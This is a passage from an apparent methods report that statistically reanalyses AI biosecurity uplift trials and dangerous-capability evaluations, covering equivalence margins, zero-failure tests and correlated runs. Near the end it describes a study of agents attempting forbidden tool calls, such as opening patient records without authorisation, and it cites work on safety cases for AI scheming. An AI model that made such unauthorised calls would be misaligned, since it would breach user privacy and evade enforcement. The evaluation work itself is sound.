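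These ratings are opinions about uplift and don't measure it. The same is true of the feedback from an exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it without one. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Mythos 5.1 after only ten weeks, which leaves little time for a new trial between versions.

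Other companies have relied on expert judgement. Google once had specialists judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. This tested only the models' answers, so it could not show whether people achieved more with the models' help.

Amazon's study is much larger and set its threshold in advance, but the threshold can miss a severalfold increase in a plan's estimated chance of success. On several of the scales, experts estimate that chance from 0% to 100%, and the required gain is 10 points. One panel of experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average chance of only 2.6% of causing mass casualties, so on that panel's rating the gain could not have reached 10 points even if the controls had scored zero.

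The study also counted uplift as material only if it appeared in two comparisons: people who planned with the model against people who planned without it, and people's plans before and after they revised them with the model. Under this rule, a model that helped people write new plans but did not improve existing ones would not count as giving material uplift. In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions. Reporting each difference with an interval would let readers apply a different rule.

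Reflection AI's trial shows how much the measures can differ. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten could use only Beam and the other ten only Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. An expert marked the plans on 14 points, and a formula turned the marks into a score. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

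Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, so the averages imply that the only other scores above zero were about 10 with Kimi K3 and about 4 with Beam. From these twenty scores, one could report any of the following:

| Measure | Kimi K3 compared with Beam |
|---|---|
| Ratio of averages | 16.5 |
| Difference in averages | 6.2 points |
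| Standardised mean difference | 0.5 |
| Difference in medians | 0 |
| Share of people scoring above zero | 20% against 10% |

The average for Kimi K3 would fall from 6.6 to 1.1 without the person who scored 56. Fisher's test on the number of people who scored above zero gives a one-sided p-value of 0.5, so the trial provides almost no evidence about which model helps more. Each group in the trial had ten people, and Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

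Reflection AI admits that the sample is small and that one person dominates the result. It says that, given these problems, it can only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But these problems are reasons to doubt any conclusion, including this one. The Wilson interval for the share of such novices who would score above zero with Beam runs from 2% to 40%.

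The trial also had no group with only the internet, so it can't measure uplift over existing tools for either model. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 does suit Reflection AI's question about the release, which was whether Beam adds risk beyond the open models people can already download. The comparison can't show that those models are harmless, and a novice who scored 56 after five hours with Kimi K3 is a reason to look into that model more closely. A more useful summary would have said that 1 of 10 novices scored above zero with Beam (highest score about 4) and 2 of 10 with Kimi K3 (highest score about 56), and that nobody had attempted the task without a model.

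## Worked reading of the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

Unlike Reflection AI's trial, the laboratory trial that Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 had an internet-only control arm. It also had far more participants. Its main result is still easy to misread because only nine people completed the core tasks. The trial is good evidence against some claims about uplift but very weak evidence against others.

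### How the trial worked

Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory skills, and most were studying science or engineering. Over eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The primary outcome was success at cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did each task separately, so the trial tested skills an attacker would need but not a whole attack.

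An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the model arm and 76 to the control arm. The random numbers came from a public source at times the researchers had registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result.

Participants knew which arm they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed those from the two arms together. This kept scientists who expected the models to help from judging one arm's work more leniently.

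The researchers preregistered the trial and later registered a detailed analysis plan, before unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which arm. Between the two registrations, they switched to Fisher's exact test, as described earlier, and lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. Either change could have affected the results, but the researchers couldn't have known which arm it would favour.

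### Nine people who finished

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 controls (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a risk ratio of 0.79. The published one-sided p-value is 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, at least four of the nine finishers would be in the model arm about 76% of the time.

Five participants in the control arm succeeded, so a significant result would have required 13 successes in the model arm. With 12, the model arm's success rate would have been more than double the control arm's, but p would still have been 0.06.

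Newcombe's method gives the interval for the risk difference. The Wilson interval for the model arm runs from 2.0% to 12.6%, and for the control arm from 2.8% to 14.5%. The observed difference is −1.4 points, so the lower limit is

−1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) ≈ −10 points,

and the upper limit is

−1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) ≈ +7 points.

The researchers planned the trial around a gain of 21.6 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%. The forecasts they commissioned before the results had medians of 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 points. Both gains are far outside the interval. If 27% of novices with these models could finish, a result of four or fewer out of 77 would happen about once in a million trials.

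### Precise in points, vague as a ratio

The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. This is consistent with the interval in percentage points, because doubling a success rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points, which is just inside that interval's upper limit.

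The planners had expected the success rate to rise 2.1-fold, and the median forecasts imply a rise of about 2.3-fold. Both ratios are inside the trial's interval for the ratio, but the corresponding percentage-point differences are outside its interval for the difference. The trial therefore shows that planners and forecasters badly underestimated how hard the tasks were, but not that they were wrong about how many times more often people would succeed with a model.

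The cell-culture task, at which most people succeeded, has the opposite pattern:

| | All three core tasks | Cell culture |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with models | 4 of 77 | 53 of 77 |
| Successes without models | 5 of 76 | 42 of 76 |
| Risk difference (95% interval) | −1.4 points (−9.9 to +6.9) | +13.6 points (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Risk ratio (95% interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |

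The interval in points is narrower for the core tasks, while the interval for the ratio is much narrower for cell culture. In points, the standard error of a success rate is largest when the rate is 50%. With 76 people it is 5.7 points at a rate of 50% and 2.7 points at 6%. The precision of a ratio depends mostly on the number of successes. If a and b are the successes in the two arms and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

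√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂).

The standard error of the log ratio is 0.65 for the core tasks, so a 95% interval extends from the estimate divided by about 3.6 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.6. For cell culture, the standard error is 0.13 and the factor is about 1.3. Recruiting more people narrows the interval for the ratio mainly by increasing the number of successes.

The trial provides little evidence about the ratio of success rates. When the baseline is chosen to fit the data best under each hypothesis, the observed counts are about 2.6 times as probable if the models have no effect as they are if the models double the success rate. Someone who thought these two hypotheses equally likely before the trial should still give doubling a probability of about 28%.

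The limit of 7 points is the more useful figure for a release decision as long as the baseline stays low. But it applies only to similar people given eight weeks and the same tasks. If attackers had a year and 30% of them could succeed without a model, a doubling would add 30 points. Even at the trial's own baseline, a developer concerned about gains of 5 points or more could not rule them out from this interval. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain and had not set a threshold below which a gain would be too small to matter.

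### What the planners and forecasters expected

To choose the sample size, the researchers assumed that 53% of controls would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. If success at each task were independent of the others, 13% would succeed at all three. They expected people who did well at cell culture to do well at virus production too, which raised the figure to 18.8%.

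The success rate assumed for controls when the trial was planned was nearly right for cell culture, at which 55% succeeded, but much too high for cloning (18%) and virus production (12%). The trial was designed to have 90% power to detect a gain of 21.6 percentage points from that assumed rate, so it provides little evidence about smaller effects at the lower rates actually observed.

Using the control arm's actual success rate, the researchers recalculated the power as 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. From a baseline of 6.6%, these odds ratios mean success rates of about 12% and 17%. Even the recalculated power looks too high for the test the researchers used. Adding up the probabilities of every pair of counts that is significant under Fisher's test gives a power of about 23% and 58%, so the trial would have missed a near-doubling of the success rate about three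 times in four.

The forecasts came from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that all three groups expected too many successes. The virologists overestimated most, with median forecasts of 30% without models and 40% with them. The superforecasters' medians of 8% and 16% were closer, but if 16% of novices with models could finish, four or fewer successes would happen in only about 0.4% of trials. The gaps between the groups are uncertain because the groups are small, and none of the four reported comparisons between them has a p-value below 0.05.

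The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the results: 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small downward revision seems reasonable, mainly because the trial showed that few novices could do this work in eight weeks with or without a model, and less because it found no significant uplift. Someone who had expected many successes has reason to lower their estimate of risk. The forecasters also treated uplift as an open question. When asked to imagine a 2026 trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7%.

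### Cell culture, for everyone and for regular attenders

The cell culture result favours the models most strongly. Its one-sided p-value is 0.059 for all randomised participants and 0.025 for the 128 who met the trial's attendance rule.

Intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, including those who stopped coming. It estimates the effect of giving people access to the models. Per-protocol analysis counts only those who took part as planned. It is meant to estimate the effect on people who attend fully. That effect is relevant to a safety study because a determined attacker would not skip sessions.

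Analysing only the people who attended can bias the comparison, because people decide whether to attend after randomisation and the model may affect their decision. Suppose each arm has 80 people, 40 in each would succeed, and the model makes no difference to anyone's success. In the model arm, 12 of the people who would have failed get bad advice from the model, become discouraged and stop coming. If everyone is counted in the arm they were assigned to, the success rate is 50% in both arms. Among those who attended, it is 40 of 68 (59%) with the model and 50% without it. The apparent uplift of 9 points comes entirely from excluding the 12 people who stopped coming. If the model instead encouraged struggling people to keep coming, the same analysis could hide a real benefit.

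In the trial itself, the published differences and ratios imply these counts for cell culture:

| | With models | Without models | Risk difference | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Regular attenders | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 17.2 points | 0.025 |
| People left out | 2 of 13 | 2 of 12 | | |

The model arm has 11 more successes than the control arm in both analyses. The percentage-point difference grew only because the second analysis dropped 21 people who had failed, 11 from the model arm and 10 from the control arm. It is somewhat reassuring that similar numbers left each arm, but they may have left for different reasons.

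Another weakness of the attendance rule is that people could qualify by succeeding at the tasks. They qualified if they attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or if they completed all five tasks before the end. The committee that applied the rule didn't know which arm each person was in, but blinding doesn't remove this kind of selection.

The researchers tested the secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple tests. Under Holm's method across the four individual tasks, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0125 to count as significant, so neither 0.059 nor 0.025 would qualify. The result for regular attenders also comes from testing the same comparison a second time.

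The z-test that the researchers originally registered would have given p = 0.04 for cell culture among everyone randomised. They dropped it because too few people had finished all the core tasks, but 95 people succeeded at cell culture, which is enough for the z-test to work reasonably well. Whether the cell culture result is "significant" therefore depends on the choice of test, group of people and correction. It is simpler to report the gain of 13.6 points with its interval, which runs from a slight loss to a gain of 28 points.

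People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, with an interval of one to eleven days. This analysis counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole study period, which avoids the mistake of averaging only over those who succeeded. The result supports the idea that the models helped, but it is not separate confirmation because it comes from the same people doing the same task.

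Comparing heavy and light users of the models raises a similar selection problem, since participants chose how much to use them. The odds of success at cell culture were 1.39 times as high for each additional standard deviation of use, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73. The researchers write that people who used the models more "did not perform better", but this non-significant result doesn't rule out a link between use and success. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

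### What pooling the tasks adds

After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks, which contain much more information than the nine people who finished. The separate results were as follows:

| Task | With models (77 people) | Without models (76 people) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 | 59 | 1.30 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.79 |
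| Cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.82 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.65 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.65 |

The statistical model gives each task a difficulty and each participant a level of skill. Skill matters because the same few people did well throughout. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, explains the low completion rate by multiplying the chances of success at each task. That calculation assumes the tasks are independent, but if they were, only about two people in the trial would have finished, instead of nine.

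The statistical model also includes a separate effect of AI access for each task, under the assumption that these effects vary around a common average. It uses partial pooling, which means that it estimates the average and the amount of variation from the data, then pulls each task's estimate towards the average. It pulls imprecise estimates furthest because they contain the least information about their own tasks.

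A simplified version shows how the pull works. For each task, take the logarithm of the odds ratio, x, and its standard error, SE. If m is the average effect across tasks and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects around it, the pooled estimate is

w × x + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

For cloning, x is −0.20 and SE is 0.43. If τ is 0.3, m is about 0.33 and w is about 0.33. The pooled estimate is then 0.16, or an odds ratio of 1.17. Pooling with the results on the other four tasks changes the models' apparent effect on cloning from slight harm to a benefit.

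| Assumed variation between tasks (τ) | Pooled odds ratio for cloning |
|---|---|
| Unlimited, each task on its own | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 |
| None, the same effect on every task | 1.40 |

The researchers' full model does the same but also includes participants' skill. It estimates the main outcome by predicting each person's results on the tasks and calculating how often people would pass all three. The estimated risk ratio moves from 0.79, based on nine finishers, to 1.32. For a "typical" task of this kind, including one that nobody in the trial attempted, the model estimates a 1.42-fold increase in success (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

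The pooled result depends on the assumption that the five effects are similar enough for each to be informative about the others. This is plausible, since the same people used the same chatbots for every task. But five tasks are too few to show how much the effects vary, so the result also depends partly on the prior for that variation. The researchers compared versions of the model by how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. Adding participants' skill improved the score by about 54 points, but pooling the effects improved it by only 2. The data therefore strongly support including differences in skill, but barely favour pooled effects over separate ones.

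There is also reason to think cloning was different. Rodriguez and colleagues read the chat transcripts and found that mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice on a choice that people had to get right before the laboratory part of the task could work. Bad advice on one step can make someone fail despite good help with the others, and pooling tends to hide this kind of problem. By 2026, models no longer made several of these mistakes, so the assumption of similar effects may suit newer models better than those in the trial.

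The 1.42-fold figure is easy to misuse because it is an estimate for a single task, whereas *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) applies it to step-by-step progress. The researchers' estimate for the whole sequence is 1.32. A 1.42-fold gain on each of three tasks would multiply to a 2.9-fold gain overall if the tasks were independent, but success in the trial was concentrated in the same few people. Active Site also gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the "average novice". That is much narrower than the interval from the main outcome's counts, so it probably relies on pooling too.

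The researchers describe the likely average uplift on a task as "modest" and stress that the credible interval excludes effects above 2.6-fold. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about an 85% chance that the models help on a typical task and about a 13% chance that they at least double success. A developer who considered a doubling dangerous, and a missed danger 20 times as bad as a false alarm, would act once the chance of a doubling reached about 5%, and so would act on this result.

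Pooling is still a sensible way to analyse a study like this, and evaluators use similar methods to analyse tests of AI models alone. For example, *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies hierarchical Bayesian models to complex AI evaluations. The Active Site researchers also published results from four versions of their statistical model, with and without pooling, so readers can see how much the choice matters. The next trial would give stronger evidence if its researchers registered the statistical model and its priors beforehand.

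### Progress through the steps

Many participants failed a task after completing most of it. For four of the tasks, the researchers therefore recorded the furthest step each person reached and estimated whether people with models tended to get further. The probability that the models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

These probabilities are weaker evidence than they look. When a prior is nearly flat, the probability of a positive effect is close to 1 minus the one-sided p-value, so 81% and 96% correspond roughly to p-values of 0.19 and 0.04. They are also only the probabilities of any benefit, however small. The four results come from the same participants, so they are not four separate confirmations.

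Active Site also points out that the model arm did better at 16 of 17 steps. If each step were an independent, fair coin flip, a result at least this lopsided in the model arm's favor would happen about once in 7,000 trials. But the steps are not independent. A person who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a few capable people in one arm can put it ahead at many steps. The 1-in-7,000 figure therefore makes the result look stronger than it is.

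The result also depends on what counts as a step. The first step in each task was reporting that you had started it, and in three of the tasks the next steps were requests for materials. A model might encourage people to start a task without making them more able to finish it. The analysis also assumes that the models multiply the odds of getting past every step by the same amount. In cloning, participants with models were ahead until the last step and then behind, which doesn't fit that assumption well.

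For one of the cloning steps, the trial counted 56 people in the model arm as requesting the correct materials. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of them had requested several options, only some of which were correct. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate among people who had made the right choices was 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

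This weakens the evidence that the models helped people through that step, though the effect on the comparison depends on how often control participants also asked for several options. It also weakens the common explanation that novices failed because a chatbot can't teach hands-on skill, since some of them failed because they carried out the wrong plan.

### Planning a repeat

In a commentary for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the trial argues that much of its value lies in the baseline it measured. Experts had disagreed about how many novices could do such work at all. With this baseline, a gain of, say, 15 points in a later trial would be easier to interpret.

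Planners of that trial can also use the measured baseline of 6.6%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a repeat with 153 people would have about 86% power to detect a rise of 15 percentage points from that baseline. Reaching 95% power for the same rise would take about 111 people per arm. Detecting a doubling with 95% power would take about 440 per arm, nearly six times as many as in 2025.

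The commentary also warns that the trial may understate how much the models could help people more practised at using them. Forty percent of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although images could have helped with troubleshooting. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and the trial provides no direct evidence about models released since.

Four of 77 novices with mid-2025 AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without them (a difference of −1.4 percentage points, 95% interval −10 to +7). This makes a gain of 15 percentage points or more very unlikely under these conditions, but does not rule out a doubling of the low success rate. Results on individual tasks and steps mostly favoured the AI group modestly, most clearly in cell culture (69% with AI against 55% without, one-sided p = 0.059), but the evidence for a benefit depends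 on uncorrected secondary results and on pooling chosen after the data were collected.

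## Showing that an effect is small or a capability absent

A claim that a model is safe needs a margin and an upper limit on uplift, and a result of "no significant difference" provides neither. The margin is the smallest uplift that would change the evaluators' decision. In an uplift study, the natural choice is the smallest effect of concern. The upper limit is the largest uplift consistent with the data. The data support the claim if the upper limit is below the margin and the evaluators chose the margin before they saw the results.

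In the trial with 153 novices, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the models' effect on the core tasks is about 5.4 percentage points. If the researchers had preregistered a margin of 10 points, they could have claimed that mid-2025 models added less than that under the trial's conditions, but they could not have made the equivalent claim with a margin of 5 points.

### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary test starts from the assumption of no effect, but an equivalence test assumes that the effect is at least as large as the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, explains the most common version, two one-sided tests. The researcher sets a lower and an upper margin and calculates

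t_L = (difference − lower margin) / standard error,

t_U = (difference − upper margin) / standard error.

If t_L is significantly above zero and t_U is significantly below zero, each at an alpha of 0.05, the effect is probably between the margins. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins gives the same answer. The interval is 90% because it leaves out 5% at each end, which matches the alpha of each test.

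Drug researchers developed the method to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one, so they care about differences in both directions. Evaluators who are worried only about an increase in dangerous ability need only t_U. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend both tests, but the lower one is irrelevant to most release decisions, and requiring it can prevent evaluators from claiming that any increase is acceptably small even when t_U supports that claim.

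An equivalence test starts by assuming the model is dangerous, so a small sample makes the model harder to clear. The confidence interval is wide, and its upper limit usually exceeds the margin. In an ordinary test, a small sample instead makes a reassuring "not significant" result more likely. Alpha also has a different meaning in an equivalence test, where it is the highest acceptable chance of clearing a model whose true uplift is at or above the margin.

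With a margin of 10 points, a study can end in four ways:

| 90% interval for the uplift | Significantly above zero? | Significantly below the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to +6 points | No | Yes | Any uplift is probably too small to matter |
| +2 to +8 points | Yes | Yes | The model helps, but too little to matter |
| +4 to +20 points | Yes | No | The model helps, perhaps enough to matter |
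| −8 to +24 points | No | No | The study can't settle the question |

"No significant difference" describes both the first row and the last.

### RAND's scores against two margins

In the RAND exercise, the teams with chatbots scored 0.22 points below the others on the nine-point scale, with a standard error of 0.46. With so few teams, the multiplier for a one-sided 95% limit is about 1.82 instead of the usual 1.645, so the upper limit is

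−0.22 + 1.82 × 0.46 ≈ 0.6 points.

The test passes with a margin of 1 point, where t_U is about −2.7 and the p-value is 0.012. It fails with a margin of half a point, where the p-value is 0.07. If the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous chatbot must be no more than 1%, the test also fails with the 1-point margin, because 0.012 is above 0.01.

The full procedure with margins of −1 and +1 fails too, because the 90% interval runs from −1.05 to +0.6. Only the lower test fails, and it fails because the chatbot might make attack plans worse, which is not a reason to withhold it.

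For LLM A alone, the upper limit is about 1.6 points, so the study cannot rule out an effect larger than even the 1-point margin. The viability score also combines two results with opposite signs. Mouton and colleagues report that teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than controls on operational feasibility (p = 0.14) and 0.50 points lower on biological feasibility. The upper limit for the operational difference is about 1.9 points.

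The study was also too small to show safety reliably. If chatbots made no difference and scores varied as much as they did here, a study of this size would rule out a 1-point effect a little under two-thirds of the time. Ruling out a half-point effect 80% of the time would take about 60 teams instead of 12.

### A margin chosen after the results

Mouton and colleagues set no margin, so these calculations only illustrate the method. A developer who already knows that the upper limit is 0.6 can declare anything below 0.7 harmless. Any study can pass if the margin is chosen after the results are known, so passing does not test the claim.

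Lakens suggests that researchers with no theory or cost estimate to guide them set the margin at the smallest effect their study has the power to reject. With 100 people per group and 80% power, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. This is a reasonable way to be open about a study's limits in psychology, but in a safety evaluation it would give developers a reason to run small studies. With ten people per group, the same rule gives a margin of 1.3 standard deviations, so a developer could call a very large uplift negligible. Evaluators have to base the margin on the harm they want to prevent, and if they can't run a study large enough to test against that margin, they can't claim that the uplift is small.

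Lakens also advises stating the margins in any abstract that reports equivalence. "Equivalent within 1 point on a nine-point scale" is much harder to misquote than "equivalent".

### A model that never succeeds

When evaluators test a model alone, they often want to show that it can't do something. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this an inability argument, meaning that the system could not do the task even if no one tried to stop it. In 2024, developers relied mainly on such arguments to show that their systems could not cause catastrophes.

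*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns the claim that a capability is absent into a one-sided test. The evaluator chooses a limit p₀, such as a 1% success rate, and assumes that the true rate is at least that high. The evaluator rejects this assumption if n independent trials produce too few successes to be consistent with it. The p-value is the probability of seeing that few successes or fewer if the true rate were exactly p₀.

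The calculation is simplest when the model never succeeds. At a true rate of p₀, each trial fails with probability 1 − p₀, so all n fail with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p₀, this probability has to be 0.05 or less:

(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀).

For a limit of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 failures in a row. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row give an upper limit of about 3/n. The eight test suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* have 250 to 2,100 prompts each. At best, the smallest could show that a rate is below about 1.2%, and the largest that it is below about 0.14%.

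Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on how many times people can try, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts will probably succeed at least once.

The requirement of no successes at all is also hard on harmless models. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. About a quarter of such models would succeed at least once in 299 trials and fail the test. Allowing a few successes in a longer test helps:

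| Successes allowed | Trials needed to put the rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The figures above come from the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) method. Wilson's method, which Arawjo recommends for a single success rate, would put the one-sided limit below 1% after only 268 straight failures. But a model with a true success rate of 1% fails 268 times in a row about 7% of the time, rather than the stated 5%. Wilson intervals are accurate on average, but the exact method is better for a safety claim because its error rate never exceeds the stated one.

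When harmful outputs are rare, finding none in a test is weak evidence that the harm rate is acceptable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, and compares the hypothesis that its harm rate is acceptable with the hypothesis that the rate is twice as high. This result reduces the odds of the higher rate by about 93% if the two rates are 0.5% and 1%, but by only 23% if they are 0.05% and 0.1%.

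Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities lacked the power to support their policy claims. They also provide corrections for testing many capabilities at once, including Bonferroni's. As in drug trials, whether a correction is needed depends on the claim. A developer that calls ten capabilities absent only if all ten tests pass needs no correction. If it instead removes the safeguard for each capability whose test passes, Bonferroni's correction raises the number of failures required per capability from 299 to 528.

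### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Evaluators can save trials by checking the results as they come in, but only with a stopping rule designed for repeated checks. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 trials, sees one success, extends the test to 473, sees a second success and extends it to 628. Each stopping point is valid on its own, but together they give a model with a true success rate of 1% about a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%.

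More frequent checks raise the false-positive rate further. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports simulations of a school experiment with no true effect, in which researchers tested for significance after every ten pupils per group and stopped at the first significant result. By 100 pupils per group, 19.5% of the experiments had produced a false positive, compared with 5.1% when researchers tested only once, at the end.

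Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific success rates after every trial. Suppose the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.1%. A failure is slightly more probable at the acceptable rate, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of that rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each success multiplies them by 0.1. The odds start at 1. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, the evaluator stops and declares the capability absent if the odds reach 19, or present if they fall to 1/19.

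A model that never succeeds passes after 326 trials. One success adds about 254 unsuccessful trials to the number needed to pass, and a model that succeeds twice within roughly the first 180 trials fails the test. If the true success rate is 0.1%, the test takes about 390 trials on average. A test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates takes 628, so the reduction is close to the 40% maximum that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give.

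The saving depends on naming the two rates in advance. Methods that stay valid however often researchers look at the data, and whenever they stop, can be less likely to detect a real effect than a fixed test. In the simulated school experiment, one such method detected a real effect 17% to 21% of the time with 200 pupils per group, while a fixed test of the same size detected it 52% of the time.

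### A thousand runs worth 182

The figure of 299 assumes independent trials. Evaluators often run the same task several times, because a language model's output is partly random and repeating a task takes less work than writing a new one. But a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason, so these runs are usually not independent.

Suppose there are m runs of each task and the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ. The effective number of independent trials is

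total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

For 100 tasks with ten runs each and a within-task correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. Running each task 100 times would raise it only to 198, and no number of additional runs would raise it above 200. Adding ten new tasks with ten runs each would bring it to 200.

If all 1,000 runs fail, the upper limit is 0.3% for independent runs, about 1.6% for a correlation of 0.5, and 3% if every run of a task always has the same result. The correlation can't be estimated from these runs because every result is the same. Evaluators can borrow an estimate from similar tasks that the model sometimes completes, or count each task once and accept the 3% limit. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by models with tools, uses exact one-sided limits. It generated two responses from each prompt template, so it also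 reports the more cautious results that count each template once where this matters.

If evaluators care only about these 100 tasks, for example because they are a fixed list of dangerous procedures, repeated runs are still useful because they show how often the model succeeds at them. The correction applies to claims about tasks outside the list.

### Forbidden tool calls in six models

Several of these problems appear in *Mind the GAP*, a study of AI agents by Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), who are unusually open about them. They tested whether six models would misuse tools, for example by opening patient records without authorisation. For each combination of model, system prompt and level of enforcement, they tested 84 variations of scenario and wording three times each, for 252 runs.

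The study compared three system prompts for each model, which made 18 comparisons. All 18 were significant at 0.05, and 16 were significant at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0028. The test treated the three runs of each combination as independent, so the study repeated it 100 times with one randomly chosen run of each. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons stayed significant every time. The other three lost significance at least once, but this doesn't prove that correlation between runs had created a false result, because discarding two-thirds of the data would weaken a comparison even if the runs were independent.

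Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether software that blocks forbidden calls also makes models attempt fewer of them. No model showed a significant change, and the largest difference was 4.5 percentage points. With 252 runs per group, the study had 80% power only for differences of 10 to 13 points. They therefore conclude that they could detect no deterrent effect, "not that deterrence is definitively absent". They are less careful in their introduction, where they write that models attempt forbidden calls "at the same rate whether or not enforcement is active".

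Reporting an upper limit would have prevented this inconsistency. If the 4.5-point difference was in the direction of deterrence and about 30% of runs were safe, the one-sided upper limit is about 11 points if runs are independent and about 14 if runs of the same combination have a correlation of 0.5. The study therefore can't exclude a deterrent effect of 10 points.

In the same study, the researchers checked the scoring by giving the models legitimate requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never triggered the rule for forbidden actions in 648 runs. The published 95% interval is 0% to 1%, but the runs came from only 12 scenarios, repeated under different prompts, wordings and levels of enforcement. If all runs of a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 12 independent trials, and the one-sided upper limit would be 22%. The right upper limit is probably between 1% and 22%, since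 changing the prompt does change what models do.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

A developer may want to show that a new model is not much more dangerous than one already on the market. Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because a hard task is usually hard for both. Arawjo recommends such paired comparisons, with an interval for the difference.

Suppose an old model completes 80 of 400 dangerous tasks and a new one completes 92, a rise of 3 points. If the developer ignores the pairing, the one-sided upper limit for the rise is about 7.8 points. But suppose both models completed 68 of the tasks, the new one alone completed 24 and the old one alone 12. The standard error then depends mainly on the 36 tasks where the results differed:

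√(24 + 12 − (24 − 12)²/400) / 400 ≈ 1.5 points.

The upper limit falls to about 5.5 points, so a margin of 6 points passes with the paired analysis and fails without it.

Pairing helps less when there are few pairs. Comparing RAND's teams within each of the four scenarios reduces the standard error from 0.46 to 0.37 points. But with only four pairs, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.82 to 2.35, so the upper limit rises slightly, from 0.61 to 0.66.

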